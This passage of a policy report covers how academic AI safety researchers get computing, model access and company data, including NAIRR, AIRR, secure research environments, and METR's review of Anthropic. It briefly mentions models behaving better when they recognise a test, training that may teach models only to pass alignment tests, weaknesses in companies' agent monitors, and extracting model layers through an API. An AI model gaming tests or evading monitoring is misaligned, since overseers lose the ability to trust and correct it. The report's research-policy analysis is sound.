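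Open-weight models are less useful for explaining why a fault exists. Developers usually publish the weights without the full training data, so a researcher who finds that a model deceives its users may not be able to trace the behaviour to its source. Researchers can study causes by training small models from scratch, then test large open-weight models to see whether the same behaviour appears in models close to the most capable ones. A convincing study would do both and would need a large award. Even then, it would not prove that the cause was the same in the larger model.

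### Whether researchers need computing most

Researchers' accounts of what limits their work mostly date from before 2025, and they cover AI research in general rather than safety. The most detailed account comes from the May 2024 NSF workshop. Gil and Jha report that participants considered national investment in AI computing insufficient but spent much of their discussion on the difficulty of using existing machines.

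Many academics preferred a small cluster of their own to a large shared one because their own was always available. They work to conference deadlines, and a long queue in the final week can make them miss one. Moving software from a laboratory's own cluster to a national machine also took more effort than many thought worthwhile. Participants wanted some guarantee of service before relying on national resources. Exploratory projects were also at a disadvantage because applicants had to predict the results of experiments they hadn't yet designed.

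Staff time was another limit. Graduate students often ran their groups' computers, which meant replacing failed parts and updating software instead of doing research. Participants thought professional engineers should take over this work. Preparing data also took considerable effort, and institutions could rarely share sensitive records.

These were the participants' views rather than survey results. They observed that most academic AI projects needed a small or medium amount of computing and only a few needed a great deal, which fits the published costs of safety research well. Staff at supercomputer centres could easily miss how common the smaller projects were, because the few large ones used most of the hours.

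Besiroglu and colleagues examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with industry members used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. The researchers attribute the gap to money, engineering skill and companies' easier access to data centres, but also to academics' wider range of subjects, some of which need little computing. The hardware figures can't separate these causes and predate the rapid growth in spending on language models.

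Published figures for computing use suggest that the main limit depends on the experiment. If a fine-tuning project takes 1,000 GPU hours, a Gateway award would cover ten projects in three months, and the largest Open Access award would cover 1,400 in a year. No university group has enough people to design, run and write up that many, so once a group has a modest allocation, another researcher would help it more than additional GPUs. A group that wants to train models from scratch is limited first by computing and then by engineering. Tice and colleagues' run would take more than three days even on 256 GPUs, and someone has to keep such a job running when a chip fails.

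Public programmes could relieve both shortages by attaching engineers to large awards. AIRR's largest award is worth about £2.8 million, and a tenth of that would pay for about three engineers for a year, at an assumed £90,000 each. In exchange, the team would lose 140,000 GPU hours, enough to train two of the 24 models the full award could support. If the engineers prevented a few failed runs, the team would recover those hours.

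## Access to models and company data, and freedom to publish

A large computing award, even with engineers to support it, does not give a research team access to what the developer of a closed model holds. The developer decides who can see the model's weights, internal activations and training data, as well as records of how customers use it and any unreleased versions.

Reuel and colleagues define access broadly, as the ability to interact with AI systems, including their internals, and to obtain relevant data without unacceptable loss of privacy. They list outside access to models and user logs as open technical problems, separate from providing computing resources.

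### Levels of access

| Access | What the researcher can do | Safety question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read answers | Will the product give harmful help or misbehave in a given situation? |
| Extended interface | Read the model's full reasoning, see the probability of each token, or use a version without safeguards | What could the model do if someone got past its safeguards? |
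| Remote fine-tuning | Retrain the model on the developer's machines | Can a little retraining remove the safeguards or bring out hidden abilities? |
| Internal signals | Record and change the model's calculations | Does the model process a lie differently from an honest mistake? |
| Full weights | All of the above, without the developer's help | Does a new way of finding or removing a fault work? |
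| Company data | Study training data, usage records and results from unreleased versions | Where did a fault come from, how often does it occur, and what did the company know? |

Tests through a public interface can prove that a model has a fault, but they are weak evidence that it has none. Suppose an evaluator sends 33,000 different requests, about as many as in Tice and colleagues' test, and sees no harmful answer. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 11,000, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). A company handling 100 million such requests a day could still have about 9,000 failures a day. The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, which evaluators can check only with the company's usage records.

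An extended interface shows evaluators more than ordinary customers see. Developers often give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and safeguards can make a model refuse a task it could do. An evaluator who uses a version without safeguards learns what a thief or a determined user might get out of the model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test, and signals from its internal calculations might reveal this even though its answers alone won't.

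Researchers with a model's full weights can run experiments that the developer did not plan for, and the model can't change halfway through a study. If they only have access through an API, the developer can alter or withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. But weights do not show where a fault came from. Researchers need company data to find that out, and they can often study the data without running the model.

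### Company programmes for researchers

*After the Award* examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing, as they stood on 19 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of the ten.

| Programme | What it gives | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | API credits | 1 year |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Accounts | Not stated |
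| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | API credits | Not stated |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Accounts | 1 year |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Project credits | Not stated |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Mixed | 1 year, or about six months for high-risk uses |

Most of these programmes give researchers credits or accounts for using a model, which offer little more access than the public interface. They still help, because researchers can't use a grant of GPU hours to pay an API bill. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is the closest fit for safety researchers, since it was set up to support work on safety and alignment. OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 in credits, which would cover a test like Tice and colleagues' at about $50, but not the $1,700 version in which the model reasons before it answers.

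Most of the ten programmes explained clearly who could apply, and nine stated at least one condition of eligibility. They were much less clear about what happened after selection. Six gave no duration, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Between five and seven, depending on how one reads the terms, did not specify who was responsible for how people used the access. In eight or nine, the terms did not show that a winner could start the intended work without further approval from their institution.

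The last figure is the weakest because it includes unclear cases as well as confirmed obstacles, and because the two AI-assisted readings behind it classified only five of the ten programmes the same way. The readings matched every time on duration. They found only three hidden requirements for institutions in the application rules across all ten programmes, although Olga Lavinda, the chemist who wrote the paper, had expected many.

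Lavinda also followed her own award at an unnamed American university. A company had given her team a workspace with 25 accounts. The university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data, and received an automatic ticket. Eighteen days later she had received no decision, no request for documents and no name of anyone who could decide. The university had still not replied when she published the paper.

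One case can't show how common this is, and Lavinda was reporting on her own dispute. A safety team would probably face more questions than a chemist, because it might want to make a model produce harmful material on a university account. Universities could shorten the wait by publishing who decides, what evidence they need, how long a decision takes and how to appeal it. The University of Maryland already publishes the ways to use Claude there, including those without central support.

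### Studying a model's internals remotely

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives outside researchers access to the internal signals of large open-weight models, so each team doesn't have to load its own copy. NSF announced $9 million for the project in 2024, and Northeastern University in Boston leads it.

A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary laptop, using software called NNsight. The program specifies where in the model to record or change a value, for example to suppress a signal that seems linked to deception. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF's computers, which already have the model in memory. The computers run the model with those changes and return only the values the researcher asked for.

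This arrangement avoids much of the idle GPU time in interactive work because many teams can share one loaded model. If 20 teams shared the 34,560 GPU hours needed to keep a trillion-parameter model loaded for 90 days, each would use 1,728, well within an AIRR Gateway award. The teams would have to take turns, but a researcher who spends 20 minutes thinking about a result would no longer leave 16 GPUs idle.

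NDIF serves open-weight models, so researchers cannot use it to study a company's closed product. However, a developer could run the same kind of service on its own machines and let outsiders record a closed model's internal signals without receiving the weights. The developer would then see every experiment, and it would have to ensure that the returned values did not reveal what it wanted to keep secret.

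### A secure environment for closed models

A more ambitious proposal is to put a closed model in a secure research environment, much as data custodians do with health records. The developer would install a copy on isolated machines, perhaps at a national computing centre. Approved researchers would run experiments there and take out only results that had passed a check. The Five Safes framework, which UK Biobank uses, can be used to examine the idea.

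| Test | Question for a closed model | Possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this research on safety? | Review by specialists, with no veto for the developer | Some safety research also advances capability |
| Safe people | Will the researchers protect the model? | Vetting, confidentiality terms and no stake in a rival | Researchers may later work for a rival |
| Safe data | What could the model itself reveal? | Tests for memorised records before installation | Nobody can delete secrets from weights as they delete names from a table |
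| Safe settings | Could someone copy the model? | Isolated machines, personal logins and activity records | An insider could still steal it |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal weights, trade secrets or dangerous material? | Size limits and an independent output check | An important secret can fit in a sentence |

The reviewers who assess projects would need to understand safety research and not work for the developer. A developer with a veto could block the studies most likely to embarrass it. The developer should still be able to warn reviewers that an experiment might expose its secrets, but someone else should make the decision.

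METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has confidentiality rules that would suit the test of people. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by code name. This limits both leaks and the number of colleagues who can check the work.

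Safe data is harder to achieve for a model than for a table. A company's model could reveal private material from its training data, a risk that UK Biobank's oversight committee raised about models trained on participants' records. The committee named several protections for outside researchers to examine, including differential privacy, which adds controlled noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. Developers normally have to add this noise during training, so it can't protect a model that has already been trained. The environment's staff would instead have to test what the model has memorised and check its outputs for private material the tests missed. Publishing weights carries the same risk, because anyone who downloads a model can keep trying to extract records from it.

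Secure settings would matter even more for models than for data, because a stolen model would be useful immediately. The committee wanted UK Biobank's airlock to control what researchers bring in as well as what they take out. An environment for models would need both controls, since a researcher could bring in a program that smuggles out weights.

Output checks might work better for weights than for health records because weights are so large. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If each project could export 100 megabytes a day, one project would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to export a whole model. Fifty projects together would need 200 days, so the operator would also have to limit the total exported across all projects. By contrast, a single day's 100 megabytes could hold 200 characters about each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants.

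Internal signals are also large. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording them all produces 2 megabytes per token. A million tokens would produce 2,000 GB, twice the size of the model, so researchers would have to analyze the data inside the environment and export summaries.

Size limits do not protect everything. A one-page description of how the developer trained the model could be very valuable to a rival. A large collection of the model's answers could help someone train an imitation. Numerical outputs can also reveal part of the model itself. In 2024 researchers recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public API for less than $20, using the probabilities it returned. A checker would therefore need to understand the research, and checking would take far longer than measuring a file.

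The developer reasonably worries that outsiders will be easier to attack than its own staff. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026, attackers stole a key it used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Small academic groups usually have less money for security, which is a good argument for one well-protected environment over many separate copies.

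### Voluntary and compelled access

Company programmes and secure environments both depend on the developer's consent. By contrast, Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers get data from social media platforms, online shops and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, even if the company would prefer not to share it.

The researcher applies to a national regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously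 endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides.

This procedure takes companies' secrets into account, but somebody other than the company judges whether a secret justifies a refusal. A researcher turned down by a voluntary programme normally has nobody to appeal to.

The Act took a long time to have any effect. It began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but the detailed rules for access to non-public data took effect only on 29 October 2025. The first enforcement concerned an easier right, to collect publicly visible data. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research. A similar delay in AI would span several generations of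 models.

The Act also covers only part of what safety researchers want. It would apply to a chatbot only if the Commission designated the service as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, usage records would fit the Act's concept of data much better than weights or unreleased models would. A law written for AI developers would have to name weights and unreleased models and require a secure place to study them.

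American developers have made voluntary commitments instead. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A pledge can take effect much faster than a law, but the company chooses the evaluator and can pick one it expects to get on with.

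### Donated resources and their terms

The AI companies and cloud providers that lend resources to NAIRR may set their own rules, so a researcher could win a public award and find that a private contract governs the experiment. This is hard to judge from the public terms. *After the Award* found that the terms did not state who was liable for how winners used the pilot's resources, or make clear whether winners needed further approval from their institutions.

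Ordinary commercial terms are poorly suited to safety research. OpenAI's standard terms of use, for instance, have forbidden customers to bypass safety measures, try to discover the underlying components of its models, or use the outputs to develop competing models. But evaluators have to try to bypass safeguards to test them, and interpretability researchers want to discover a model's underlying components. A team that trains a small model on a large model's answers, to see whether the small one picks up a fault, might seem to be developing a competing model.

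A company can waive such terms for research, and it may never enforce them against a careful academic. But a researcher who relies on the company's tolerance could lose their account halfway through a study. A written promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith, often called a safe harbour, would remove most of this risk. NAIRR could ask every model donor to make this promise.

Publication needs separate terms. A short, fixed delay is defensible when a team has found a way past a model's safeguards, because the developer needs time to fix the problem. A company's right to approve the paper is much harder to defend, because the company could block findings that were merely embarrassing. American export rules give universities another reason to refuse such a right. They largely exempt basic research that researchers are free to publish, so a group that accepted a veto could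 lose the exemption and need licences for some foreign members. Letting the sponsor review a paper only to remove its own secrets does not forfeit the exemption.

A donor can influence research without putting anything in a contract. A team that hopes for more credits next year may choose a gentler title or test a different company's model. NAIRR could reduce this pressure by pooling credits from several companies, so that no project depends on the company whose model it is testing. It could also buy some API access with public money. Good terms for donated credits will matter more if Congress passes the House bill, because the bill would bring no new appropriation for buying access instead.

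### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at the company. It shows that a company can let an outsider see a great deal, even if little of it may reach the public. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers from 12 August to 29 October. By Brinsa's account, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. A public computing award could not have replaced this access.

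Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, but METR was entitled to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the report's findings depended on the redacted information.

Anthropic used that right, and METR reported that the redactions covered most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the missing material was hard to describe without revealing it. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. This is a serious limitation because METR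 also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The review still gave the public information that Anthropic's own report had not. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

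Earlier redactions had mattered much less. METR (2025) found the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risk justified on balance. In a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought publishing the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to public understanding. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Except where METR noted otherwise, the redactions in that report left out nothing important to its conclusions.

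The subject probably explains much of the difference. An evaluator can often describe how well a company guards against sabotage without revealing how it trains models. Evidence that AI is speeding up research consists largely of details about that research, which a rival would want. Anthropic's reason also has some merit on safety grounds, since helping rivals advance faster could increase the danger. But the company's right to redact matters most on this subject, which is also where outside scrutiny is most needed, because Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting almost any good evidence.

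### How independent METR was

METR was mostly independent of Anthropic in its questions and methods. Brinsa reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, although Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR was only partly independent in what it published, because it could publish any conclusion but not all the evidence for it.

In a published review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which suggests that it did not punish the criticism. METR also published summaries of three-week tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

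Since October 2026, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Working alongside Anthropic's staff should help METR notice what a formal request would miss. It could also make the evaluators more sympathetic to the people they are assessing, a familiar problem with inspectors who work inside banks.

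Money is a smaller worry. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR discloses this support and has a policy on conflicts of interest. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, twice what NSF awarded the NAIRR Operations Center for five years. METR could therefore pay to use public models, but it could not buy access to Anthropic's internal records. Anthropic's strongest influence over METR is therefore its ability to end that access.

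A university group could rarely get such an arrangement. Each new evaluator takes up staff time and adds a security risk, so a company can embed only a few. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it. It named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its other evaluators, and was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

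Some critics think even honest reports by trusted insiders are not enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can check accounts privately because accountants agree on how to prepare them. AI safety experts still have to work out what good evidence looks like, and Cotra thinks they can't develop standards from judgements that outsiders can't examine.

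This is a strong argument against treating METR's verdict as final, but a weaker one against having the review at all. A company could let a second evaluator see the same evidence and publish a separate judgement. It could also set an end date for each redaction. A training method that is valuable to rivals in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and publishing it then would let others check METR's reasoning with little harm to Anthropic. A neutral arbiter could settle disputes about redactions, as regulators do under the Digital Services Act.

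### Dependence on government

Public funding would free researchers from some of these pressures but expose them to others. A government that pays for the computers, approves the staff and controls the secure environment could use any of these powers to obstruct a project. It might do so for political reasons, since ministers who have promoted an AI company, or invested in one through a fund such as Sovereign AI, may not welcome evidence that its product is dangerous. A security agency may also want to keep a newly discovered weakness secret in order to exploit it.

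A university team working through the AI Security Institute would depend on companies as well as the government, because the institute needs developers' goodwill. METR works with the institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, but it is funded by donations, so no single ministry can close it by cutting a grant.

The best protection may be to split these powers. One body could allocate the computing, another could decide on access to models, and a third could check outputs, with written reasons and a deadline for each decision. The third body would look for private records, stolen weights and dangerous instructions, but could not remove a conclusion because it was embarrassing. This would be slower than letting one agency decide everything. For studies that can't wait, researchers can use open-weight models, which they can test and write about without asking the developer or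 a ministry if the licence allows it and they have enough GPUs.

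## What safety researchers have obtained so far

Public programmes have supplied some safety researchers with GPUs, and several 2026 papers credit Isambard-AI, NAIRR or ACCESS for the computing they used. Nobody appears to have published a total for safety research. The official figures combine users and projects from all subjects, so most of the direct evidence comes from individual papers and a few funds dedicated to safety.

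### What the evaluations measured

The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's first phase, a £250 million investment, for the British government. Salmon reports that the evaluators called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable", since government infrastructure usually takes years. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two-fifths of all users said access to AIRR had led to innovations or to new products or services.

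That last figure is hard to interpret. Users were judging their own work, and Salmon gives no survey size or response rate. If 100 people answered, chance alone could have moved the result by about ten percentage points in either direction. Salmon also mentions no comparison group, such as similar researchers who applied and were turned down, so readers can't tell how many users would have produced the same results on a university cluster or rented chips.

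The question also suits companies better than safety researchers. Discovering that a safeguard fails is useful, but a researcher may not think of it as an innovation, a product or a service. A companion report on Britain's spending on AI computing has a similar limitation. Its central estimate is a return of £6 for every £1 of public money, but estimates of economic returns can't easily include the benefit of preventing accidents.

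The evaluation also describes better conditions than users have now. AIRR's capacity met demand during the period studied, before start-ups' allocations began to strain it. The machines have since fallen in the world rankings, Isambard-AI from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th between November 2025 and November 2026.

The main figure for NAIRR comes from Bruch, who reports about 900 research teams and educators for the first two and a half years, some of whom were teaching courses. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, saved a copy of the pilot's home page on 20 March 2026, when the page listed more than 670 research projects and 67 classroom awards. The pilot had announced its first 35 projects in May 2024, so it had since added about 28 research projects a month. This is fast growth for a programme that depends on borrowed machines, but the count doesn't show how much computing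 each project used or what it produced.

NAIRR has had no published independent assessment comparable to AIRR's. NSF's evaluation plan of May 2025 (NSF, 2025) put the NAIRR pilot first among three evaluations for the 2026 fiscal year, if resources allowed. NSF chose all three partly because they would support upcoming decisions. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, and NSF does not appear to have published any findings. By then it had made its largest decision about NAIRR's future, awarding $35 million for the NAIRR Operations Center, without having published an evaluation of the pilot.

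### Why safety projects are hard to count

No one seems to have published a count of NAIRR's safety projects, though it should be possible to make one. According to the NAIRR Pilot's instructions to applicants, the programme posts the title and abstract of every project it supports, with the lead researcher's name and institution. AIRR's published totals do not separate safety from other subjects.

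Searching paper titles for keywords would be an unreliable way to identify safety research. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) used Isambard-AI, but "alignment" here means steering a generative model towards outputs that score well on a chosen measure, a technique with many uses unrelated to safety. A keyword search would also miss a study of deception whose title used none of the expected words.

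The number of safety projects counted in NAIRR can depend heavily on the search terms. The AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* lists projects that IBM and the Alliance, a group promoting open AI development, support through NAIRR. Of the first five titles, one is about interpreting models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and another is about the reliability of AI agents. The other three are about routing requests, analysing data over time and saving memory. Searching for "interpreting" finds one safety project, and adding "reliability" finds a second, although that project's title suggests that it is about completing transactions correctly, which is closer to database engineering.

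A better rule would count a project if its abstract states that a main aim is to find or reduce harm from AI systems. Two people could apply the rule separately, then discuss any disagreements. They would not need to read all 670 abstracts. If ten of a random sample of 100 qualified, the true share would probably be between about 5% and 15%.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, studied a random sample of NSF's grants for AI research from 2018 to 2022. Its paper *Trust Issues* estimates that about 10–15% of the money went to "trustworthy AI", which it defined as including interpretability, robustness, privacy and fairness. Robustness, or how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs, received the most, at about 6%.

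If NAIRR's research projects followed the same pattern, between 67 and 100 of them would concern trustworthy AI, including about 40 on robustness. These estimates are rough because they are based on shares of grant money rather than shares of computing projects, and because the grants predate both NAIRR and the rapid growth of research on language models. Much work on privacy and fairness also falls outside alignment and evaluation, so the number of safety projects in that narrower sense could be well below 67.

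### What general programmes have supported

NAIRR is a general programme, but it gave priority to safety in its first round, whose theme was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Of the 35 winning projects, 27 received access to NSF-funded machines and eight to Department of Energy machines, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

The first-round projects in the National AI Research Resource pilot included research on the safety of language models, but also a model for aquatic sciences and a system for identifying agricultural pests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists AI safety alongside deepfake detection and medical diagnosis. The round's theme therefore seems to have restricted the selection only loosely. A safety researcher whose proposal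 was rejected could reasonably question why the pest project was selected, though it may have been better designed or may have needed a machine with spare capacity.

One of the first awards gave Vivek Srikumar's project at the University of Utah 20,000 hours on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Srikumar studies how to compress language models to run on smaller devices. According to the University of Utah, the difficulty is making a model much smaller without corrupting what it learned in training. Doctoral students at Utah then used DeltaAI, a related machine, to test the accuracy, reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of compressed models, according to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), which operates DeltaAI.

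This project is a borderline case of safety research. Much of the work concerns efficiency, but compressing a model could weaken safeguards that worked in the full version, and a developer's tests of the full version would not reveal this. If the 20,000 hours were GPU hours, the award was twice the size of an AIRR Gateway award.

At least five papers from 2026 that are more clearly about safety acknowledge computing from public programmes. Three used Isambard. Tice and colleagues used it for experiments on making models safer by adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data. They found that the benefit lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but left open whether the method would prevent more sophisticated misbehaviour. They also credit open-source groups, including EleutherAI and Hugging Face, with making this kind of research much easier. The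 team did not have to write its own software for training across many chips or collect a whole training dataset, so free tools partly made up for the shortage of engineers.

The other two Isambard papers are *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). The first warns that training a model to behave consistently can also entrench its faults. The second, from the non-profit Geodesic Research, is about midtraining, a stage between a model's general training and its final training as an assistant.

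In the United States, *NeuronGuard* (2026) had two NAIRR awards for work on making a model's safety training harder to undo. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used DeltaAI through two ACCESS allocations.

| Paper | Published | Public computing | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | January 2026 | Isambard | Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference |
| *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* | June 2026 | Isambard | AI Security Institute |
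| *NeuronGuard* | August 2026 | Two NAIRR awards | None named |
| *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* | September 2026 | Isambard, through the AI Security Institute | API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic; philanthropic funding |
| *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* | October 2026 | Two ACCESS allocations | Two clusters at Carnegie Mellon University; NSF grants; company fellowships |

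*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* both state that the work, or its compute-intensive part, was possible only because of access to Isambard. Tice and colleagues give the same credit jointly to Lindley Lentati, Cambridge Inference and Isambard's operator. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened without this support. The claim is believable for Tice and colleagues, though, because one of their training runs would take seven months on the four GPUs a typical academic has. The American papers make no such claim, and the ACCESS team could also use two clusters at its own university.

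Judging by the award numbers, the two American teams each appear to have received one award in 2025 and another in 2026. If so, safety researchers can get repeat support from general programmes, which matters because a single award seldom lasts more than a year.

Five papers can't show how well the programmes serve the whole field. Teams that got computing time but found nothing may not have published, and those that were turned down had no award to acknowledge in their papers. Many safety researchers also work entirely on other machines. Salmon reports that almost half of the computing users in Technopolis's survey relied on local or private clusters, even though the survey probably over-represented users of national facilities.

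### A way into Isambard through the AI Security Institute

Geodesic Research got its time on Isambard from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body with guaranteed capacity on AIRR. AISI therefore shares at least some computing with outsiders, which makes its reserved capacity more useful to independent researchers than the official descriptions suggest. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* also acknowledges support from AISI and its parent ministry, but credits the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for the access.

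This may be the best way for a non-profit to get a large amount of public computing in Britain. AIRR's 2026 call for large projects was for AI in science, and Gateway would have required Geodesic to share the costs or qualify as a research organisation. AISI's staff know the field, so they can judge a proposal on midtraining without needing the subject explained.

However, AIRR's main web page does not list this option. A researcher who already knows people at AISI can ask about it, but an equally good researcher without those contacts may never learn that it exists. AISI also has its own research interests and relationships with developers. If it refused an applicant whose findings might embarrass the government or an important partner, the applicant would have no published criteria to rely on.

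Geodesic's project also shows that a safety team may have to combine several sources of support. The team ran its experiments on public GPUs, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported the organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic donated API credits, which the team used to generate training data and to grade results with other models. A grant of GPU hours alone would not have covered salaries or use of the companies' models.

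### Funds created for safety

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Alignment Project is the largest of the dedicated public programmes discussed here. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it began in July 2025 with over £15 million and reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, after more partners joined. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60.

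About one in 13 applications to the Alignment Project succeeded, compared with just over half of the proposals in INCITE's 2026 round. The project's initial application was probably much less work than a 15-page INCITE proposal, so more people applied speculatively. Even so, many more researchers want to work on alignment than the project could support.

Alignment Project winners received between £50,000 and £1 million, and the project can add cloud computing and API credits. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each team gets its own mix of cash, computing credits and expert help. The cash can pay for salaries, which almost no computing programme covers. The credits are also useful because 85% of the academic AI researchers in the 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cited had no budget for cloud computing.

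An equal split of the £27 million would give each team £450,000. That would pay two researchers for two years, at an assumed £90,000 each per year, and leave £90,000. At £2 per GPU hour, the remainder would buy 45,000 hours, close to the smallest award in AIRR's Open Access call.

Three of the funded projects show why a flexible package helps:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
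- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to design rules for AI systems. One of their questions is how a system's behaviour changes when its designers make it remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

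The economists may need very few GPUs, but the Stanford team has to test its method at a meaningful scale. Neither group could easily have led an AIRR project, because AIRR requires the work to be done in the UK.

The Alignment Project has started to produce results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which it funded with Coefficient Giving, appeared in September, 14 months after the project began. Both outside researchers and companies are studying alignment midtraining. Tice and colleagues published their results from Isambard in January, and in March OpenAI published its own study of how far the method generalises. Independent researchers were thus able to test the method while a developer was still working out its limits, though the timing doesn't prove that one study led to the other.

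For the September paper, researchers also used AI to suggest ideas and run experiments under their supervision. If AI agents design and run more of a small safety team's experiments, the team could use up its computing time much faster, and large awards would become more valuable to it.

AISI's other grants are smaller. Its Systemic Safety Grants support research on how society can withstand AI failures in areas such as healthcare, finance and energy. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase offered £4 million of a planned £8.5 million, for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. AISI selected 20 projects, completing its first round of grants. These projects are further from alignment, and most probably need less computing.

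The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI misuse, weak safeguards and similar problems. Universities and non-profits in any country can apply if the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) finds them eligible. The timetable in AISI's *Grants* implies a decision about eight to ten weeks after the first application, which is much faster than INCITE and about as fast as ACCESS's largest tier.

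AISI normally pays Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. A university can easily wait for the money, but a new non-profit with a one-year grant of £200,000 would have to cover about £17,000 of costs itself for the first month's work. Shortlisted applicants also develop their proposals with an AISI sponsor, which should improve the projects but gives a government body some influence over the questions independent researchers ask.

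| Programme | Budget | Awards | Size of award | Can pay salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
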